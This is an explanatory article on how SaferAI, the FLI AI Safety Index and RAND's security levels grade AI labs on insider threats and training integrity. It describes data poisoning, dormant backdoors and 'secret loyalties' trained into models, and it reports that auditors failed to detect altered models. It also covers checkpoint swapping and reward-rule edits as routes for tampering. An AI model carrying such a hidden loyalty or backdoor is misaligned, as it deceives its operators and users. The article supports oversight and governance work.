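# How independent scorecards grade AI labs on insider threats and training integrity

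## Insider threats and training integrity at an AI lab

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have to give many of their staff access to the training data, code and models that most need protection. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to a lab's systems, or someone using that person's access, misuses it. An insider might copy a model and pass it on, or alter a model during training so that it behaves in ways its developer never approved. Security researchers have studied copying at some length, but have studied alteration much less.

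Several groups outside the labs now publish scorecards that grade companies on safety, and some of their criteria touch on insiders. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' written commitments. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades the companies. AI Lab Watch, the website of the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored labs on their safety practices, including security. Other research teams check whether companies have kept public pledges, such as the ones they made to the White House in 2023.

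### Who counts as an insider

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Insiders can cause harm intentionally or unintentionally. According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), the UK's authority on personnel security long used "insider" only for people who exploit their access for unauthorised purposes. In 2023 it widened the term to everyone with access and began calling the minority who cause trouble "insider threats". A promise to "monitor insiders" can therefore mean watching all staff or only a few suspects.

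Four quite different people fit under the heading.

Careless employees mean no harm, but they may put a file where others can read it or approve a change they have not reviewed. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts identified casual conversation and conference talks as major leak risks for research secrets, and technical controls alone do little about either.

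A malicious employee acts out of grievance or ideology, or on the instructions of a foreign intelligence service. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rate insiders as only moderately likely to tamper with a model, partly because the threat of prosecution deters them. US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. When none is, the deterrent is weaker because, as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main computer-crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model using legitimate access.

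An employee may lose control of an account simply by falling for a convincing email, and the lab's systems then record the outsider's login as valid. Giving contractors access adds to the risk. According to the 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model in April of that year through access the company had given to a third-party contractor.

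Senior leaders who act outside approved procedure are hard to classify as insider threats. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an insider as someone authorised to use a system who uses it "in a way not approved by those who granted the authorization". This fits an engineer much better than a chief executive, who may be the one granting the authorisation. Almost anything a chief executive orders counts as approved, unless the company has a written procedure that binds them too. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and put pressure on internal reviews. They cite Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. Leaders in those cases deceived outsiders on a large scale, but none of the cases involved an AI model, so the argument rests on analogy. Banerjee and Aarne also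 worry about junior researchers, who handle the training pipeline every day and attract less notice than an executive would.

AI systems are starting to appear on such lists. Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust, quoted in Security Magazine, includes AI agents that work with delegated privileges, and Martin and Mercer think their definition of an insider still works with "entity" in place of "person". For access purposes, an agent that can edit training code is another account, and its owner may not be monitoring what it does.

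### Theft and tampering

Information security separates confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted. Weight theft, which is copying a model's weights (the learned parameters that hold its abilities) without permission, breaches confidentiality. The company still has a sound model, but so does someone else. A model has training integrity if it was trained with the data, code and objectives its developer approved, with no hidden changes. If training integrity fails, nothing is missing, and the company itself delivers the altered model to its customers.

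Stealing a model's weights also requires moving far more data than tampering does, which matters for the choice of defences. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so a cap on how fast data can leave a server hinders theft. The cap would not stop tampering, which needs little data and sends it in the other direction. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents, roughly 290,000 tokens (word fragments) in all, were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, though the number of documents needed barely rose with size over the range tested.

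Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which is tampering that only makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes the model work for the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to catch most sabotage. Subversion ranges from a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions, to backdoors that stay dormant until a trigger appears, to secret loyalties.

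*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secret loyalty as a disposition to serve a particular person or group that is deliberately trained into a model and not disclosed to operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that person or group the principal, which could be a hostile state or an executive of the company itself.

The word "deliberately" is hard for outsiders to apply. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the work by Kwon and colleagues, recounts that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Outsiders cannot determine from the model's answers whether that explanation is right, but they might be able to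 with a reliable record of who changed what during training.

Some forms of this danger are nearer than others. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations without a trigger. But in laboratory experiments, Lamerton and Roger (2026) have already trained small open models to have a narrower loyalty, favouring a principal under specific conditions.

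### Where a change could enter

Training happens in stages, and an unapproved change could enter at any of them.

In pre-training, a model learns from an immense body of text, much of it scraped from the public internet. Outsiders can try to plant material there, but they can't control whether filters remove it. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, mostly private data sets, and altering those usually takes inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this private data less strictly because they think of poisoning as coming from the internet.

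Training code determines how the data is processed, including what the filters remove. Weakening a filter can do as much harm as adding a bad document, and the data set itself still looks unaltered.

An insider could also change the model's aims by editing the reward or grading rules, and the edit may be a few lines long. During much of post-training, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

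Companies save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Someone with write access could replace an approved checkpoint with another. The standard defence is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which no longer matches if the file changes. Hashes work well for a finished model but poorly during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with.

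Release approval is the last safeguard before a model reaches customers. The company should release the version it tested, with the standing instructions it approved. Both can be checked if the company kept a written record of what it approved.

### The controls and the traces they leave

A training-integrity control prevents or detects unapproved changes to training. Some of the measures below, such as vetting and tight access limits, also guard against theft. Provenance records do little to protect confidentiality.

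| Control | What it does | Trace an outsider could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Screens people before and during employment | The policy, the roles it covers, counts of completed checks |
| Least-privilege access | Gives each person only the access the job requires | Permission lists, and the number of people able to alter data, code or weights |
| Two-person approval | Stops anyone from making a sensitive change alone | Approval records with names and times, including every override |
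| Tamper-evident logs | Record actions so that later edits to the record show up | The log, with a check that nothing is missing |
| Data provenance records | Track where training data came from and what happened to it | Source addresses, dates, filtering steps, and which model produced any synthetic data |
| Independent retesting | Has people outside the training team test the model again | Test reports, and a fingerprint linking the tested version to the released one |

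Retesting has the most discouraging evidence against it of any control, though it seems to suit an outside grader because it does not depend on the company's paperwork. Auditors who could only question the models that Lamerton and Roger had altered failed to tell them from unaltered ones under realistic conditions. Asking a model directly about its loyalties never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of what they were looking for. Examining a model's internal workings can catch backdoors that questioning misses, but it requires access to the weights. Graders therefore have to rely heavily on records made during training.

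Those records also have weaknesses. Two-person approval offers little protection if the second person reports to the first, and an override that leaves no entry defeats it altogether. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore asks developers to apply zero-trust rules to executives too, so that no one gets access because of their position alone. Banerjee and Aarne would like a record of the weights, data and settings at every step of training, but concede that storing it all would probably create a major bottleneck. Splitting knowledge of the data filters between teams makes it harder for one insider to learn how to get past them, but it also slows the work and gives more power to the few people who see the whole pipeline.

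All of these traces are inside the company. Outsiders can examine them only through an independent audit, a check by an outside party with access to non-public evidence. Without an audit, outsiders have only the company's word that the traces exist.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of lab security uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

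| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, least-privilege access, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logging of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider threat programme, multi-party authorisation, restricted software interfaces to the weights |
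| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output rate, logs protected in hardware, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervised physical access for everyone |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It used the experts' answers to estimate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it defends against, and made adjustments after further consultation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the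 number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

RAND's scale doesn't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND says they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL3 covers employees who have a grudge or work for criminals or a rival firm. RAND also lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates as attack methods, and an employee recruited by a major intelligence agency has that agency's resources behind them, which puts the case at SL4 or SL5. A lab that meets SL3 is therefore protected against some insiders, but perhaps not the most dangerous ones.

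RAND built the scale for weight theft. Its report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, excludes model integrity from its scope and omits the poisoning of training data from its list of attacks. Some of its measures, most obviously multi-party authorisation, also help against tampering. Others are less relevant than they sound. The "integrity checks" at SL3, for example, compare a system's configuration with a known good copy but don't check what a model learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, have since extended the five levels to the theft or leakage of research ideas. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent scale for tampering.

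*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the frontier companies at roughly SL3. This is one commentator's overall judgement, not based on scores for each company, and the SL scale was designed around the theft of model weights. A lab could therefore earn SL3 and still let a single engineer edit a post-training data set without anyone else reviewing the change.

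## How SaferAI grades written commitments

SaferAI grades each company's safety framework, a published policy on how the company will identify and manage severe risks from its models. Outsiders can read these frameworks themselves, but they can seldom observe which attackers a lab could withstand, which is how RAND's scale ranks labs.

Many AI companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a frontier AI safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI, had made the same commitment but had not published a framework, so they have no score. When SaferAI released its ratings in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025)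 reported that even companies known for touting safety, such as Anthropic, fell far short of strong risk management.

Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. SaferAI took them from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. They calculate that a company matching the best mark any of the twelve received on each criterion would score only 51%.

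### From 65 criteria to one percentage

The 65 criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds possible harms and works out how they might happen. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and the thresholds it sets to stay within that limit. Risk treatment covers the protective measures and the monitoring that shows whether they still work. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks. The researchers gave the criteria within each heading different weights, based on their own view of what matters most.

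SaferAI gives each mark one of seven values. A company gets 0% if its framework leaves the subject out, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Marks of 75%, 90% and 100% are for increasingly complete answers. One researcher gave the initial marks under the first three headings, and another gave those for governance. Two others then reviewed all the marks, looking for weak reasoning and for companies that had received different marks for similar text.

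SaferAI scores firm wording such as "we will" higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should settle what a company will do before a risk arrives, while staff, regulators and the public can still examine the plan. xAI lost marks for discretionary wording in 2025. In the February version of its framework, it committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In the August version, it dropped that commitment and said only that it might give vetted testers unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed its promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to something it "may" do.

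SaferAI based its first ratings, in October 2024, on every public document, including research papers and model cards (the reports that companies publish about a model's tests and limits). It now reads only the frameworks, for three reasons. First, a framework commits a company to continuing a practice, whereas a model card may describe something the company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unforeseen dangers, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a grader can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, large companies publish far more than small ones and could score higher through volume alone. Third, model cards vary so much in depth, even within one company, that they are hard to grade consistently.

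The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer but leaves out evidence. If a lab described a new approval rule for training code in a model card, it would get no credit until the rule appeared in the framework.

### The marks for security

SaferAI assesses security mainly in two places. Under risk analysis, it checks whether a company has said how secure a model must be once it becomes dangerously capable. Under risk treatment, it grades the company's "containment measures", its term for information security controls meant to stop a model from being stolen or escaping the company's systems.

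The containment grade is based on three criteria. How precisely the company defines its measures counts for 60%, and proof that they are good enough counts for 40%. The third criterion, outside verification, replaces the combined score of the other two if its own score is higher. A company could therefore keep its security arrangements private and still score well by committing to a strong external check.

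The table gives the marks from Stelling and colleagues. "Stated threshold" is the mark for describing in words how secure a model must be.

| Company | Stated threshold | Measures defined | Proof they suffice | Outside verification | Containment grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 74% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 34% |
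| OpenAI | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 33% |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 34% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Cohere | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 8% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| Magic | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

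Amazon ranks first on containment because its framework has nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards that protect its models. Microsoft ties specific measures to levels of capability for its high-risk models. Anthropic, which sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), lists detailed measures for ASL-2 but describes the more demanding ASL-3 mostly by the outcomes it should achieve. OpenAI similarly gives details for models of "High" capability but none for the more dangerous "Critical" ones. xAI states that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" but doesn't say what they are. Naver lists no containment measures.

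The ranking changes when SaferAI grades companies' goals for how secure a model should be. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, leads with 90% because it describes security goals for each level of capability and names the attackers it wants to guard against. Google DeepMind gets 75% for adopting RAND's security levels and giving reasons for each choice. Meta also gets 75%, for commitments such as limiting access to a small number of experts at its critical level. OpenAI gets 10% because it does not say how much security would be enough.

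Meta sets a fairly clear security target but says almost nothing about how it will meet it, while OpenAI lists security measures without a target. An outsider needs both the target and the measures to judge whether the security is adequate, and no company scores 75% or more on both.

Google DeepMind also scores 50% on a separate criterion for quantitative security thresholds because it uses RAND's levels. Ten of the twelve companies score zero on that criterion. The levels are only loosely quantitative, since they describe attackers in prose. They also cover only theft, so a company can earn these marks without any standard for training integrity.

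No company scores above 50% for proof, which would require showing in advance that its measures will meet its own threshold. Amazon gets 50% because it uses formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software behaves as specified. SaferAI's reviewers say Amazon has not proved that its overall security is sufficient, but they give partial credit because the technique could help prove it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get 25% for testing their measures.

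Stelling and colleagues credit only Anthropic and OpenAI with referring to an actual process for outside verification, and give them 25% each. G42, Microsoft and Cohere get 10%, the mark for a bare acknowledgement. Anthropic had planned independent audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI requires independent security audits for High-capability models but gives no detail for Critical ones. The 25% does not raise either company's grade, because each already has 40% from the other two criteria. Amazon has no outside verification, and this does not lower its grade.

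### How Amazon's 74% becomes 18%

Amazon has by far the best containment grade, but its overall score is exactly at the median because of the weights listed in the paper's appendix.

| Step | Amazon's marks and their weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment measures | Definition 90% × 0.60, proof 50% × 0.40 | 74% |
| Putting measures in place | Containment 74% × 0.35, safeguards against misuse 25% × 0.35, assurance against loss of control 10% × 0.30 | 38% |
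| Monitoring | Capabilities 13% × 0.40, safeguards 0% × 0.40, openness about results 21% × 0.10, new risks 5% × 0.10 | 8% |
| Risk treatment | Putting measures in place 38% × 0.50, monitoring 8% × 0.50 | 23% |
| Overall | Identification 11%, analysis 16%, treatment 23%, governance 22%, each × 0.25 | 18% |

Most of the drop is in risk treatment. Amazon describes its safeguards against misuse, such as filters on what users type and what the model answers, but doesn't say which of them apply to which dangerous capability. SaferAI also found no commitment to keep monitoring whether safeguards work after their initial assessment, so it gave Amazon zero on a criterion worth a fifth of the risk treatment score.

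Containment makes up only 35% of half of a quarter of the overall score, or about 4.4%. Amazon's 74% on containment therefore contributes roughly 3 of its 18 points. If xAI, which has 0% on containment, copied Amazon's security text word for word, its overall score would rise from 16% to about 19%. The thresholds for containment, which SaferAI grades under risk analysis, add about 1.7% to the weight of security, bringing the total to about 6% of the grade.

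SaferAI grades all of risk management, and theft is one danger among many, so giving it a small weight is defensible. But the overall score is nearly useless as a guide to security. Meta scores above Amazon overall despite a containment grade of 10%, and xAI scores only two points below Amazon with a containment grade of 0%. Anyone interested in insider threats has to look at the grades for individual criteria, and preferably at the passages those grades are based on.

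### Insiders and changes to training

SaferAI's glossary gives insider threat programmes and access controls as examples of containment measures. The containment criterion requires only that a company define its planned or existing measures precisely for each security threshold, without listing any particular measure. Describing staff vetting can therefore help a company's mark, but a detailed framework can score very well without mentioning it.

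Amazon, for example, scored 90%. According to the passages that SaferAI's reviewers quote, engineers and data scientists must belong to the right permission group and log in with a hardware token before they can access model data. Amazon also encrypts that data, isolates its computing clusters and logs network traffic. These are sensible defences against outsiders and employees who don't need access. The passages contain nothing about background checks or what an authorised employee might do. Network logs are also more likely to expose theft than a small edit to a training file.

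The quoted text does cover changes to code, in its description of formal methods. For critical security software, Amazon's engineers write a model of how the program should behave and prove that the code matches it. The proofs run again whenever anyone changes the code, and the system automatically rejects any update that fails. This integrity control applies equally to trusted employees and intruders, but it protects components such as encryption and authorisation. Nobody has an equivalent mathematical description of what a training data set or a reward rule should contain, so the method is hard to apply to the parts of training an insider would want to alter.

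Amazon also says that every software and AI project must pass a security and safety review by a central team. This means a second group examines each project, but the review does not require a second person to approve each change.

Amazon's data checks come closest to protecting training integrity, but SaferAI grades them elsewhere, as a safeguard against misuse. The company says it reviews training data at various stages to find and redact material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. The quoted description leaves out who can change what the review looks for, so it is unclear how well the review would work against an insider.

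Anthropic's ASL-2 measures cover six areas, two of which, workforce and compartmentalisation, relate directly to insider threats. Its planned security audits would have tested whether a sample of controls worked in practice, which could reveal a skipped approval. Anthropic also commits to compulsory security training for staff, which addresses careless employees more than malicious ones. SaferAI counts this training under risk culture rather than containment.

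Stelling and colleagues say that Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 requirement on resistance to insiders one week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that needed ASL-3 protection. Both the change and the lack of a justification helped keep the company's score down. Comparing the two texts made the change plain to graders, though it would have been invisible in a single overall security rating.

A few of SaferAI's governance criteria are relevant to leaders who bypass procedure. They cover internal audit, having an executive risk officer, and whether staff can safely report violations. Most companies score zero on the first two. Anthropic gets 90% on reporting because its staff can anonymously tell its Responsible Scaling Officer about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it has promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. An engineer who received an improper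 order to alter a model would therefore have a way to report it. The reporting criterion makes up less than 1% of the overall score.

### The case for grading the text

Outsiders can hold a company to a published commitment. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires signatories to supply a framework. Whether a company writes "will" or "may" is worth grading because a regulator may one day have to decide whether the company kept its word.

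SaferAI explains its marks in unusual detail. For all 780 combinations of company and criterion, it publishes the mark, its reasoning, suggestions for improvement, and either a supporting quotation or a note that it found none. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words. A company that thinks its 25% should be 50%, or a critic who thinks the 25% is too generous, can point to the sentence they think the reviewers misread.

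Readers can also redo the arithmetic, because SaferAI published the component scores and weights. The containment grades of all twelve companies follow exactly from the 60/40 rule, but some other scores are inconsistent. For example, G42's governance score is 38% in the main results and 42% in the appendix, and Amazon's assurance score is 10% in the paper but 12% when calculated from the printed weights. Errors of this size barely affect the overall scores.

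SaferAI's criteria stay fixed, so it can compare successive versions of a company's framework. Google DeepMind lost marks between versions 2 and 3 for replacing the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and for making updates to its safety arguments optional. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text. They object mainly to unexplained changes.

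Because the scores depend so heavily on wording, they also date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, the company released version 3, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short. Anthropic explained its reasons at length. The older scores, including the 40% for containment, don't apply to the new policy.

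### The case against

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can earn marks by writing well about security, whatever it does in practice. They take the frameworks at face value and check whether they describe a process, but cannot tell whether the process is good. A company that promises an outside audit would get the same mark even if it hired an auditor with little expertise or independence. A lab with excellent security but a terse framework would score badly.

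The scores for Amazon and Anthropic suggest that the way a company arranges its text also affects its grade. Amazon describes one set of security measures and doesn't tie it to the point at which a model becomes dangerously capable. SaferAI's reviewers noticed this, assumed the measures would apply to dangerously capable models as well, and gave Amazon 90% for definition. Anthropic separated its ordinary tier from its higher one and received 50%, because only the ordinary tier had detailed measures. Anthropic may have lost points for being explicit about a gap that is harder to see in Amazon's single list.

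Small judgements also have large effects. Lowering the mark for definition by one step, from 75% to 50%, takes 15 points off a company's containment grade. Microsoft leads Anthropic on containment by 49% to 40%, but it would have scored 34% if the reviewers had judged its definitions one step less complete. Stelling and colleagues accept that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed isn't always sharp, and say they repeated their reviews until few disagreements remained. Agreement between separate teams would be stronger evidence than agreement within one, but they report no trial in which outsiders scored the same frameworks independently.

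Companies with less at stake may find bold promises easier to make. Stelling and colleagues treat Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the leaders in capability, but on 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside this group received the top mark. This could mean that the leaders have something to learn from the others or, as Stelling and colleagues also suggest, that the others face less pressure to carry out what they publish.

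G42 raises a more specific problem because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the paper discloses several times. G42 came third overall, and its 90% for stated security thresholds is the highest mark on that criterion. This could happen without bad faith, since people who know what a good framework should contain will tend to write one that scores well on their own criteria. Readers can check the 90% against the published passages, and G42's wording is indeed specific about which attackers should fail to obtain the weights. SaferAI also gave only 34% to the measures meant to achieve that goal. Still, using an outside reviewer for G42 would have been an easy precaution.

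## How the FLI AI Safety Index grades by expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence to grade safety frameworks, but a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The panel also grades five other subjects and reads much more than the frameworks, including model cards, research papers, press reports and companies' survey answers. A lab could therefore get credit for a security practice that isn't in its framework.

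The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published the Index about twice a year since late 2024. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July, and FLI's home page lists no later one.

### From evidence to grades

The edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute chose them mainly by their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and made sure to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Amazon and Microsoft, which have SaferAI's two best grades for containment, are not among the nine.

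FLI's staff gathered evidence on each company up to 3 June 2026 and set it out under 37 indicators, which are topics such as bug bounties or watermarking. The indicators fall into six domains, shown here with Anthropic's grades.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Anthropic's grade | As a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | 2.3 |
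| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published policies, under SaferAI's four headings | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and risks, and positions on regulation | B+ | 3.3 |

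In April the staff also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about internal deployment (the company's own use of its models) and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. These four topics cover 34 of the questions, and none of them is security. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and this was the first time xAI had not replied since the Index began.

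Seven reviewers then graded the companies. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI says it picked people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Each reviewer read the evidence for the domains in their field, gave every company a letter grade in each, and could add comments.

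A short scale defines each letter grade. Under Current Harms, for example, an A requires "no meaningful safety failures" and an F means "widespread failures". The scale is absolute, so all nine companies could get an A or all could fail. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to score a company in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, each reviewer's grade in it counts for 1/42 of the overall score. If only three did, each counts for 1/18. The institute does not say how many reviewers graded each domain.

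Each domain counts equally toward the overall score, regardless of how many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighs the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four Safety Frameworks indicators makes up 1/24 of the overall score, while each of the ten Information Sharing indicators makes up only 1/60.

### Why Anthropic's letters average less than its score

The numbers in the last column of the table add up to 15.3. Dividing by six gives 2.55, but Anthropic's published score is 2.66.

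FLI most likely averages the exact domain scores, then rounds down when it prints letters. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its overall grade is a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 got a C, although it is only 0.02 short of a C+. If the domain letters follow the same rule, a B- can stand for anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0, and Anthropic's six letters would fit any overall score from 2.55 to about 2.90. For all nine companies, the average of the printed letters is lower than the published score, which is what rounding down would produce.

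FLI does not state the rounding rule, and one passage of the report gives OpenAI a C+, the grade that ordinary rounding would produce. The rule affects the letter grades that appear in news coverage. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+. It fell to a C after losing only 0.03 points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C, although their scores are 0.27 apart. xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) both received an F, but ordinary rounding would have given each a D-.

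### Where security enters

None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its own systems, though a few have names that suggest otherwise. "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities" covers paying people who find flaws in how a model behaves, "User Privacy" covers customers' data, and "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" covers whether customers can remove a model's safety measures by training it further. The institute added two indicators for the 2026 edition, on safety incidents and on military use. Another indicator records whether the company answered FLI's survey.

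The Future of Life Institute says in its list of limitations that it cannot assess what companies spend on cybersecurity to protect model weights, because they rarely disclose it, so it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is separate from protecting weights, because it concerns whether a model could help criminals break into other people's networks.

The explanation is also only partly convincing. Companies keep their security budgets private, but several publish the security measures they take or plan to take. SaferAI found enough in ten of twelve frameworks to grade them above zero on containment, and it shared its evidence with FLI. FLI could have made published security commitments a separate indicator.

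Insider threats and training integrity come under risk treatment, one of the four Safety Frameworks indicators. FLI's definition of risk treatment covers containment, defined as "controlling access to AI models", along with safeguards for released models, evidence of safety, and continuous monitoring. SaferAI grades containment separately, but FLI's grading sheet has a single entry per company for all protective measures, including both security and chatbot filters.

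A column beside the companies summarises the European Union's code of practice, under which signatories should name the attackers they want to stop and take measures against "insider threats", among other things. No company's entry contains that phrase. The table shows the closest match from each of the five companies with a published framework and, for OpenAI, also draws on the audit entry.

| Company | Security or access in the grading sheets | Safety Frameworks grade |
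|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps or improves its ASL-3 protections; lists "monitoring internal AI development" among its practices for models that automate research | B- |
| OpenAI | "Independent security audits" as part of the controls for High-capability models | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | RAND security levels "SL2+, SL3, SL4", matched to capability | C |
| Meta | "Identity controls, and logging", as safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks | C- |
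| xAI | Safety training, system prompts and filters; nothing on security | D |

Anthropic's entry mentions theft only in the company's recommendation for the whole industry, which is that developers should be able to argue that small groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via theft of model weights". FLI notes that Anthropic's own commitments are less ambitious. The entry also mentions monitoring internal AI development, which could help protect training integrity depending on what Anthropic monitors, but it gives no detail.

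The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers more detail six months earlier, in its Winter 2025 sheet. It listed access controls around Anthropic's sensitive assets, continuous monitoring, audits, and a clear statement of which attackers ASL-3 was and wasn't meant to stop. It also criticized these as broad outcomes without measurable protocols. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the 2026 entry refers only to "ASL-3 protections". Reviewers would have to remember or look up that these include limits on who can access the model weights.

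Google DeepMind's entry is the most specific about how strong security should be, and the panel credited the company for it. But the levels it chose leave a gap for insiders. The company calls for SL2+ on RAND's security scale for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate large numbers of people. RAND first covers disgruntled employees at SL3, which Google DeepMind reserves for models that can greatly accelerate AI research. SL4 is for models that can automate that research. The company also adopts RAND's "security goals and principles" without committing to RAND's concrete measures, so aiming for SL3 does not oblige it to require multi-party authorisation.

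Meta's identity controls and logs are meant to stop customers from misusing its models. SaferAI's reviewers had found that Meta promised in its 2025 framework to limit access at the critical level to a small number of experts, but FLI's risk treatment entry omits this promise.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published frameworks, so FLI summarises Chinese industry commitments that all three have signed. One asks companies to detect and deal with data poisoning and to "enforce access controls" to keep training and operational data secure. This is the most direct reference to training integrity on the risk treatment sheet, and it appears under three companies graded D- or F. FLI includes the commitments only for reference, which seems right, since signing a general pledge is poor evidence of a working control.

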